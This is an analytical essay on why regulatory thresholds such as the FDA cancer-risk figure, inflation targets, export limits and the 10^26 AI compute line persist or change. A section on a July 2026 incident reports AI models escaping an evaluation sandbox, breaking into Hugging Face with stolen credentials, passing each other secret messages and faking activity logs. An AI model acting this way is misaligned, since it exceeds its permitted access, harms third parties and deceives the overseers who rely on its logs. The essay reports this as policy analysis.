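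If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the late 1980s had taken in the maximum dose throughout their lives, a risk of one in 100 million would have meant two or three extra cancers over their lifetimes, a risk of one in a million about 240 (three or four a year), and a risk of one in 10,000 about 24,000.

Kelly, a toxicology consultant, calls the FDA's figure completely arbitrary and says that the proposed rules drew only two comments. This looks overstated, because in its 1979 notice the FDA referred to "many comments" on the 1973 figure and gave a reason for changing it. But its reasoning supported only a broad range, and the agency chose between round numbers within that range.

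Kelly has better evidence about what happened next. By 1991, officials used the one-in-a-million figure for pesticides and hazardous waste sites. Kelly's team telephoned federal and state agencies, two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), environmental groups and others to ask where it came from. None of the officials at agencies that used the figure knew its basis. One person said "My mind is a complete blank," and another guessed that it came from the chance of being struck by lightning.

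The meaning of the figure had changed too. The FDA had introduced it as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which regulators didn't need to consider a risk any further, and had specifically said it did not define acceptable risk. But officials who cleaned up waste sites often treated it as a target. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at less than one mile an hour is practically stationary, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit.

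It is harder to say how much this misreading cost. Kelly mentions billions of dollars, but also reports that the EPA never required one in a million as a single standard for waste sites. In 1990 the agency adopted a range from one in 10,000 to one in a million, with the stricter end as a "point of departure" for discussion. Kelly also cites a study of 132 federal decisions in which regulators accepted a risk of about one in 10,000 in practice, so officials apparently cited one in a million more consistently than they applied it.

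The number therefore has a mixed result on the test. Other values were defensible, and the original reason, which concerned laboratory tests for meat, never applied to a waste site. The figure moved a hundredfold within four years, while a single agency was still writing the rule, and then did not change through the *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule* of December 1987. That would fit the idea that numbers are easiest to change early. But Kelly doesn't describe anyone who later tried and failed to replace the figure, and the EPA's range suggests that regulators could work around it when they wanted to.

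### The 2% inflation target

Most large central banks now aim for prices to rise by about 2% a year. The practice started in New Zealand, where inflation had been in double digits for much of the previous fifteen years. In a television interview in April 1988, the finance minister, Roger Douglas, said he was aiming for inflation of around 0 to 1%. Don Brash, who became governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand that year, told the New York Times in 2014 that the figure was "plucked out of the air" to influence what the public expected.

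Officials then gave the inflation target a firmer basis. Price indexes tend to overstate inflation slightly because they don't promptly reflect improvements in products or shoppers' switches to cheaper ones, so measured inflation of about 1% might mean stable prices. New Zealand's government and central bank agreed in March 1990 on a range of 0 to 2%. Canada announced in 1991 that it would bring inflation down to 2% by the end of 1995, and others followed with similar figures. The US Federal Reserve publicly adopted a 2% target in 2012, and the Bank of Japan did so in 2013.

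New Zealand's own first target range was 0–2%, with 2% only as the upper limit. Its government widened the range to 0–3% in 1996 and changed it to 1–3% in 2002, which raised the midpoint from 1% to 1.5% and then to 2%. At least in the early years, a government could revise a target without losing control of inflation.

The 2% figure also got a new justification. At a Federal Reserve meeting in July 1996, the chair, Alan Greenspan, said the right number was zero if one measured inflation properly. Janet Yellen, then a governor, argued for 2%, partly because a little inflation leaves more room to cut interest rates in a recession. Central banks can't push rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. If the normal interest rate is 2% after inflation, then with 2% inflation it is 4% before inflation, which leaves about four points to cut.

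That argument depends on the normal level of interest rates, which later fell. When the Federal Reserve announced its target in January 2012, the median policymaker expected its main rate to settle at 4.25% in the long run. By 2019 the estimate was 2.5%, and it has since risen to about 3%. Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had asked with Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Paolo Mauro in *Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy* (2010) whether 4% inflation would really do much more harm than 2%, given that it would leave two more percentage points of room for rate cuts.

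No major central bank adopted a higher inflation target. Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke said in August 2010 that he saw no support for one among members of the bank's rate-setting committee. The Bank of Canada, which reconsiders its framework with the government about every five years, studied a higher target before its 2016 renewal and kept 2%. The Federal Reserve now also holds regular reviews. In 2020 it decided to make up for periods of low inflation by aiming somewhat above 2% for a while, but it dropped that strategy in its latest review, which ended in August 2025. It had announced beforehand that the review would not reconsider the 2% goal.

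This is probably hardening by most criteria. An inflation target of 1% or 3% would have been about as defensible in 1990. New Zealand's first reason for its target, to bring down expectations after years of high inflation, stopped applying in most countries long ago. The newer argument about interest rates might well favour a higher figure.

Changing the number has also become more disruptive, because people now plan around it. If someone buys a ten-year bond expecting 2% inflation and inflation turns out to be 4% throughout, the final payment buys about 18% less than they expected. The borrower gains what the lender loses, so this isn't a loss to society as a whole. But lenders who had seen one such change would worry about a second and want higher interest to cover the risk. That worry would be especially strong after 2021–2023, when inflation was well above target in many countries, because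 a higher target would look like an excuse for missing the old one.

An inflation target works partly because it stays the same and people know what to expect, so it may be worth keeping even if nobody can justify the exact value. This argument applies much less to the cancer figure. Laboratories and clean-up crews need to know the current limit, but they don't benefit much from a promise that it will never change.

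### Export limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for AI compute thresholds is a set of American limits on the speed of computers that companies could export without a licence. The government worried that foreign militaries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, using a formula called composite theoretical performance.

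Rules that took effect in January 1996 divided countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers and above 2,000 MTOPS to military ones. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the civilian limit five times in under three years.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
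|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold between the start of the 1996 rules and the last of these announcements, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough for the government to restrict its export.

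The government mostly argued that a licence requirement would hurt American companies without stopping anybody if foreign buyers could easily get machines of a certain speed elsewhere, or if there were too many such machines to track. For the 1996 limits, it relied heavily on a study by Stanford University researchers. In a 1998 report, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion about which machines were beyond control, and that the government had not assessed how countries of concern might use the faster computers.

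Congress tried to slow the increases. A law of November 1997 required companies to notify the government before they exported any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. The president could raise that figure, but had to send Congress a report justifying the change and then wait 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The procedure delayed changes but stopped none of those in the table. In *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), the GAO found that the president's report justifying the increase to 190,000 MTOPS dealt mainly with availability. It did not fully cover the military uses of such machines or their effect on national security, both of which the law required it to address.

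By then the unit of measurement was a bigger problem than the value of the limit. In December 2000 the GAO reported that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many small, uncontrolled computers to do the work of a large one. Limiting the speed of a single machine did little to stop that, whatever the limit was. The MTOPS formula also poorly predicted how well newer designs handled real tasks.

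The Commerce Department replaced the formula in April 2006, more than five years after that report. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts high-precision arithmetic operations per second and multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors (chips that apply one instruction to a long list of numbers) or by 0.3 for other chips. The department set the new limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A machine without vector processors reached the limit at 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second, since 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. Later rules raised this limit as well, to 29 trillion by 2018.

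The answer to the test's third question is clearly no, because the number changed and so hadn't hardened. The formula lasted much longer than any of the limits. It was harder to replace because Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law, and about forty countries that coordinate their export controls used it too. This fits the earlier suggestion that the benefits of a shared standard help preserve a method of measurement more than the figure attached to it.

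This is a poor model for revision, though, because the limit closely followed the market and the audits give little reason to think that it also followed the danger. A government that raises a compute threshold every time more companies reach it could have the same problem.

### The $50 billion line for banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These included tougher rules on capital, regular tests of how a bank would cope with a severe recession, and plans for winding it up if it failed. Congress wanted stricter standards for large banks because the failure of one can endanger others, but it gave no reason in the statute for choosing $50 billion over, say, $75 billion or $100 billion.

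Policymakers as well as banks criticised the threshold. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be better, because the stricter standards cost the smaller banks a lot and did little for financial stability. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the law is named after, also came to favour a higher figure. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no risk to the financial system.

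In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets were exempt from the stricter rules immediately. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion where it saw a need, and in 2019 it considerably loosened the rules for most of them.

The American economy grew by a little over a third in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018. A threshold that kept pace with it would have reached about $68 billion, so raising it to $250 billion could be justified only if the original figure had been far too low.

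Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank, where Frank was by then a director, failed two days later.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review in April 2023. He blamed first the bank's managers and board, then supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's problems and acted too slowly on the ones they found. He also found that the lighter rules of 2019 and a less assertive style of supervision had made the bank harder to supervise effectively. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

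Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Supervisors could then have acted on a breach of a formal rule months before the bank failed.

It is unclear whether that would have saved the bank. Customers had asked to withdraw a further $100 billion on the day it closed, and no 30-day requirement assumes that most of a bank's deposits will leave within two days. The Federal Reserve's crisis tests at the time also concentrated on recessions with falling interest rates, so they might have missed this bank's main weakness. Barr was also known to prefer stricter rules. The evidence suggests that the revision removed some warnings and some pressure on the bank, and that it was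 one of several causes of the failure.

By the four-part test, the $50 billion threshold was arbitrary but never hardened. Congress changed it after eight years by passing an act, one of the most demanding procedures in American regulation, even though the reason for the threshold hadn't clearly lapsed. Legislators introduced a bill to restore the old figure within days of the failure, but it did not pass.

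### What separates the numbers that moved

Numbers did not reliably last longer when the procedure for changing them was more demanding. Congress changed the bank threshold even though that required passing a law, but few journal editors have adopted a stricter significance level, which any of them could do at any time.

| Number | Who could change it | Who wanted a change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
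| 5% significance level | Each journal or field for itself | Researchers who disagreed about the replacement | Stayed in most fields |
| Cancer risk of one in 100 million | The FDA | Commenters who found it too strict | Became one in a million within four years, then stayed |
| 2% inflation target | Central banks, in some countries with the government | Some economists | Stayed |
| 7,000 MTOPS | The president, after notice to Congress | Computer makers | Rose 27-fold in six years |
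| $50 billion in bank assets | Congress | Mid-sized banks and some officials | Rose fivefold after eight years |

Someone had clear authority over each number that changed, and the people pressing for the change agreed on its direction. In the two cases with the largest lobbies, computers and banks, companies stood to save money as soon as the threshold changed. A better significance level would mostly benefit future readers of research, who have no lobby, and the scientists who would have to adopt it would also have to run larger studies. The case for a higher inflation target has a similar weakness, since the main benefit would come in some later recession.

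The official changes that lasted also went in one direction. The FDA, the presidents and Congress all relaxed a limit. Geneticists tightened theirs, but they were setting a standard for themselves, and the old one would have filled their journals with false results. If this pattern is general, safety thresholds that are easy to revise will tend to get looser, whether or not the danger has fallen. Three relaxations are too few to establish that, and at least the FDA's may well have been an improvement.

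Coordination also helps keep arbitrary numbers in place, though more in some fields than others. A stable inflation target helps people make long-term plans, and a common significance level helps readers because it limits a researcher's freedom to choose one after seeing the results. Stability matters less to an exporter, who mostly needs to know this year's limit. As with the QWERTY keyboard, a number is harder to change when many separate people have adapted to it and nobody can switch them all at once.

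All of these explanations come from looking back at five famous cases, which are a biased sample. Scholars write histories of numbers that lasted suspiciously long or preceded a disaster. They have less reason to write about a limit that an agency corrected in its second year, or about the US merger-notification thresholds, which are adjusted every year by formula. So the five cases can show that a number may become hard to change and that a revision may be careless, but not how often either happens. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list every threshold in some body of regulation from a given year, before knowing which ones became notorious, and then trace what happened to each.

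## How did 10^26 operations become the American line, and what did it miss?

The 10^26 stopgap comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce not only to replace the figure but also to "update as needed on a regular basis". It set three thresholds to use "Until such technical conditions are defined":

- 10^26 operations for models in general
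- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters in a single data centre, with machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second

The biological threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than chatbots and might help people design a pathogen. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already passed it, with about 6 × 10^23 operations. No known model had reached the general threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that threshold.

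The order gave no cost for a training run of that size, but it can be roughly estimated. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of late 2023, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that costs between $140 million and $280 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Only a few companies could have spent that much on one model.

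It is much less clear who chose the figure. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended it. The White House published no calculation behind it, and there seems to be no public account of the alternatives officials considered. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted a line somewhat above GPT-4, so that the first reports would cover the next generation of models. This is an inference from where the line stood in 2023, and the same explanation would fit a line at 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 about as well.

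### Six more uses of the same figure

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule to replace the stopgap. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. It raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so the department had evidently reviewed the technical details. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

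By then California's legislature had already borrowed the figure for a much more demanding bill. Senate Bill 1047, by Scott Wiener, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, pay for annual outside audits, and keep a way to shut their models down. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train.

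The drafters of SB 1047 also treated the compute figure as provisional. According to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the state's Government Operations Agency could set new compute thresholds by regulation. If it had adopted none by January 2027, the original definition, including the 10^26 figure, would have stayed in force until it did. The dollar amounts, by contrast, were to rise automatically with inflation.

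Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. A year later, he signed a law with the same compute figure, even though he had already pointed out the threshold's weakness. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they seem, because the second law mostly requires companies to disclose things and so does less harm if its scope is wrong.

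The Biden administration used the figure once more in its last week in office. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a set of export controls, would have required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule exempted models less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download, so the effective threshold would have risen as downloadable models improved, without anyone changing the number. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

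Newsom signed the second California bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) calls it the first American legislation to use a computing-power threshold. New York and Illinois followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws also regulate fewer kinds of company than SB 1047 would have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

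| Rule | What the 10^26 line was for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce rule (2024) | Regular reports under a permanent rule | Never finished |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties, audits, a means of shutdown | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Export licences for model weights | Dropped May 2025 |
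| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Much the same as SB 53 | Enacted 2026 |

One number is unlikely to be the best choice for all of these purposes. A government that only wants to hear about new models can set a low threshold, because an unnecessary report is a small burden. An audit or an export licence is a larger burden, which is a reason for a higher threshold. The purpose changed several times but the figure didn't, so the later drafters probably took it as given and argued about the duties. They did change other conditions. SB 1047 included a test of training cost, while most duties under SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

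Copying the order's thresholds wasn't inevitable. SB 1047 and SB 53 both used the 10^26 threshold but left out the biological threshold, which appeared in the same sentence of the order.

### How California gave up an easier way to change it

When Newsom signed SB 53, the line still did roughly what its supporters wanted. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it. The legislators also expected the line to go out of date and had drafted a simple way to deal with that.

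In July 2025, the bill would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, which would keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill passed committee by ten votes to none, but by September, amendments addressing opponents' concerns had replaced this power with yearly recommendations, according to a later Assembly analysis. Because the Attorney General could have widened the definition as well as narrowed it, companies near the line had a reason to prefer a fixed number.

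Under the final law, the California Department of Technology must assess the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, then report to the legislature. It considers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" separately, so it could recommend a new compute figure and leave the revenue figure alone. But the legislature has to pass another law to change any of the definitions.

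The department also has to weigh the practical questions that Bommasani and colleagues raised about timing, difficulty and outside checks. Compute tends to do better on these than tests of what a model can do, so the review could easily conclude that compute is still the most workable measure, even if it has become a worse guide to danger. Keeping the line at 10^26 would need a separate argument.

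The timing of the first review was also unlucky. The department said it would consider only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, and the incident that made many people in California reconsider the law happened in July.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complains that the law "lacks updateability", but it objects mainly to copying the arrangement into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, as ARI points out, so a recommendation from the department has a reasonable chance there, whereas Congress might leave the same figure unchanged for a decade. Reason Foundation is less sure even about California and leaves open whether the department can persuade the legislature.

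### Did the compute line exclude the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models escaped through an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they found a computer connected to the internet.

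According to OpenAI, as summarized by KQED, the models reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing on the incident, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own test.

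At that hearing, on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. "Threshold" is ambiguous here, because a developer has to report only if the model is a frontier model (above 10^26 operations) and the event is a "critical safety incident".

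Most public explanations concern the second condition. National Law Review lists what counts:

- access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly's paper equates with more than $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls

Nobody reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face hack, or damage on anything like that scale. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. By this account, the incident would have gone unreported whether the models took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train.

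Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who works on safety as its models scale up, gave a different explanation on 4 December. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the law.

Both could be right. If OpenAI trained the models with 8 × 10^25 operations, they weren't frontier models, and no incident involving them was reportable, however serious. If it used 2 × 10^26, the law applied to the models, but the event was reportable only if it was on the list. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

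The third item on the list matters here because it doesn't require anybody to be hurt. Mission Local reports that a later investigation by the research group METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law leaves out deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the deception was reportable, but would also have to show that it revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If that argument succeeds, whether OpenAI had to report the deception could have depended on the compute line. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had testified.

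Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill used the same 10^26 line, and the state agency would hardly have begun using its power to change it by July 2026. If the models were below the line, they would probably have fallen outside SB 1047 too. If Wiener is right, the important difference between the two bills is what they count as an incident.

California's response has been similar. Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and a report followed in November 2026, with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of them is a new compute figure, but they also include baseline standards for "all AI companies",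 which could make the 10^26 line less important if the legislature takes the phrase literally.

The evidence better supports the narrow list of incidents as the reason OpenAI owed the state no report. McCandlish may be right that the 10^26 line would have excluded the models anyway. But even with the line at 10^25, a hack that injured no one would not have been reportable unless the deception argument holds.

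### Most new Claude models were under the line

McCandlish's main disclosure was that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far fewer for some. Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier of AI capability. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

This is stronger evidence against the threshold than the Hugging Face hack, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model is meant to identify models at the frontier, and in 2026 it apparently missed most of those from one of the leading companies.

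Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the line, and many of its duties then concern only its frontier models. Before releasing a new frontier model, for example, a large developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results, according to National Law Review. If McCandlish counts operations as the law does, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish such reports for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company with similar models could lawfully publish none.

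The counting method could matter quite a lot, because California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). A developer that left out these later stages would get a lower total. IT之家's article doesn't explain which method Anthropic used.

McCandlish attributes the change to better algorithms, which accounted for much of the recent improvement in capability. Reason Foundation cites a rule of thumb that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 would need about a fifth of the compute required for the same capability in October 2023. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, possibly without much larger training runs.

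Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that a sharp threshold encourages companies to deliberately stop just short of it. Nothing in Anthropic's disclosure suggests it did this. Companies want to save compute in any case, and Anthropic was asking for a lower line that would cover more of its own models. The disclosure also reveals something to competitors, a drawback that McCandlish acknowledged.

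Other developers may not be in the same position, since McCandlish had no access to their figures and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. But the disclosure weakens one of the main arguments for using compute, that outsiders can check it. Cloud providers may be able to measure a customer's use, as Heim and Koessler argued, but the public was relying on estimates that were too high for a leading developer.

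### The proposal to use 10^25 instead

*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, says that Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53 and described 10^26 at the time as a starting point. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. The European Union uses the same figure but attaches different duties to it. McCandlish argues that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

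Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It might still miss some important ones, because McCandlish put some Claude models well below 10^26 without giving a lower limit. The new number is also another power of ten, and nobody seems to have explained publicly why it should be 10^25 rather than, for example, 3 × 10^25.

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for rules meant for the most advanced systems. Rich companies could absorb the cost more easily, which would give them an advantage.

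This argument has some merit. By the same arithmetic as before, a run of 10^25 operations costs between $14 million and $28 million at 2023 prices, and less now. A well-funded start-up can afford that. Complying with safety rules also has costs that don't shrink with a company's revenue, such as the salaries of the people who write the reports.

But the objection is much stronger against lowering the compute line for all developers than against lowering it only for large ones. Under SB 53, a company with $50 million in revenue would escape most of the duties wherever the line stood, because those duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the legislature lowered the compute threshold in the definition of "frontier model" for all developers, small firms would take on the few duties that have no revenue test. It could avoid this by lowering the threshold only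 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Sacks also said that 10^25 operations was about a hundred times below the leading models, which EconoTimes places at roughly 10^27. Four days later, McCandlish's figures showed that some of the leading models were less than ten times above 10^25. The figures undermine the idea that a line at 10^25 would mostly catch models far behind the frontier, though they don't answer the point about costs.

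OpenAI's position concerns the duties the law imposes more than the 10^26 threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, recalls that OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August the company asked the state to strengthen it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". Stronger safeguards would do little for a model that the law's definition leaves out, so the legislature would probably need to consider changing the safeguards and the definition together.

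The best defence of the existing line is that it is clear and covers few companies. Brookings explains the design as an attempt to regulate only systems that could endanger society as a whole, without burdening other AI developers. Reason Foundation also likes the narrow scope, but warns that a fixed figure will become a worse measure of the capability it was meant to capture. That warning seems to have come true quickly. But a law can stay narrow without keeping 10^26, because the revenue test already excludes most companies.

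### Has the American line hardened?

Other thresholds were clearly defensible in 2023, but 10^26 operations has remained the threshold even though most of the reasons for it no longer hold. Commerce will not write the conditions that were meant to replace this stopgap, and the threshold is no longer above the training compute of every known model. Wiener's later argument that models below the threshold lacked the ability to do critical harm looks much weaker now that some of them are among the most capable in the world.

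There is less evidence that people have found the number hard to change. Anthropic proposed 10^25 only in June 2026, and it is normal for a legislature to take more than six months to act on a proposal. OpenAI called for amendments in the second half of August, and California's legislative session ended on 31 August. The state's report came out in November, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January.

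The narrow scope was also deliberate. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They probably didn't expect the law to miss models at the frontier within a year, so their choice explains the exclusion of small developers much better than the exclusion of leading Claude models.

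The strongest sign that the threshold has become harder to change is the September 2025 amendment, which removed the Attorney General's power to update California's definition by regulation, perhaps within months. Changing it now requires a bill to pass both houses and get past the governor. New York and Illinois have since put the same figure in their own statutes, so a developer that wants one national threshold has to persuade three states. Singer and colleagues expect early choices about which companies to cover to shape how California manages AI risk "for years to come".

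For now, 10^26 seems to have survived in California because of a deliberate choice of narrow scope followed by ordinary legislative delay, under a procedure that makes hardening more likely. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature from January on the November report's recommendations. If legislators rewrite the duties and leave the compute line alone, their reasons will help show whether it has hardened. A finding that 10^26 still separates the right models would count against hardening. If they agreed that the figure was out of date but kept it to match New York and Illinois, or because they couldn't agree on another one, that would be much better evidence of hardening.

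## Why has the EU kept 10^25 when it has the power to change it?

Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, developers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that figure without a new law, whereas California's legislators removed the power to change their compute threshold by regulation before their law passed. The Commission doesn't seem to have changed the EU figure by December 2026, even though France and Germany wanted a higher one and the Commission's own spokesman had said that the threshold should change over time.

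### A number from the last days of the talks

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). These models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate their developers as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations.

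The French and German governments opposed any rules for these models because they thought rules would put their own developers at a competitive disadvantage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported at the start of December 2023 that France, Germany and Italy still didn't support the approach of Spain, which was chairing the Council.

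The negotiators settled on two tiers, with light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". They used compute to separate the two. By 7 December, a compromise text automatically put every model above 10^25 operations in the upper tier, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement the next day.

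Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the figure. The Commission said the aim was to capture the frontier models of the time, according to a copy of a news report, techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The Commission also said the negotiators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would be covered. The figure fits the stated aim, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, about 5 × 10^25. The European threshold was slightly below these leading models, whereas the American one, set a few weeks earlier, was above every known model. A threshold of 8 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 would probably have captured much the same models.

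People immediately criticised the threshold from both sides. The day after the agreement, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high because, to his knowledge, it covered only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI association, had already objected to using compute to identify risky models, and complained that the last round of talks had tightened the criterion.

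The legislators didn't expect the number to last. They called it an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time" in an explanatory passage of the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*).

### What happens when a model crosses the line

The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have them.

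Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training will take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to make this estimate before the main training run starts. The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining the calculation.

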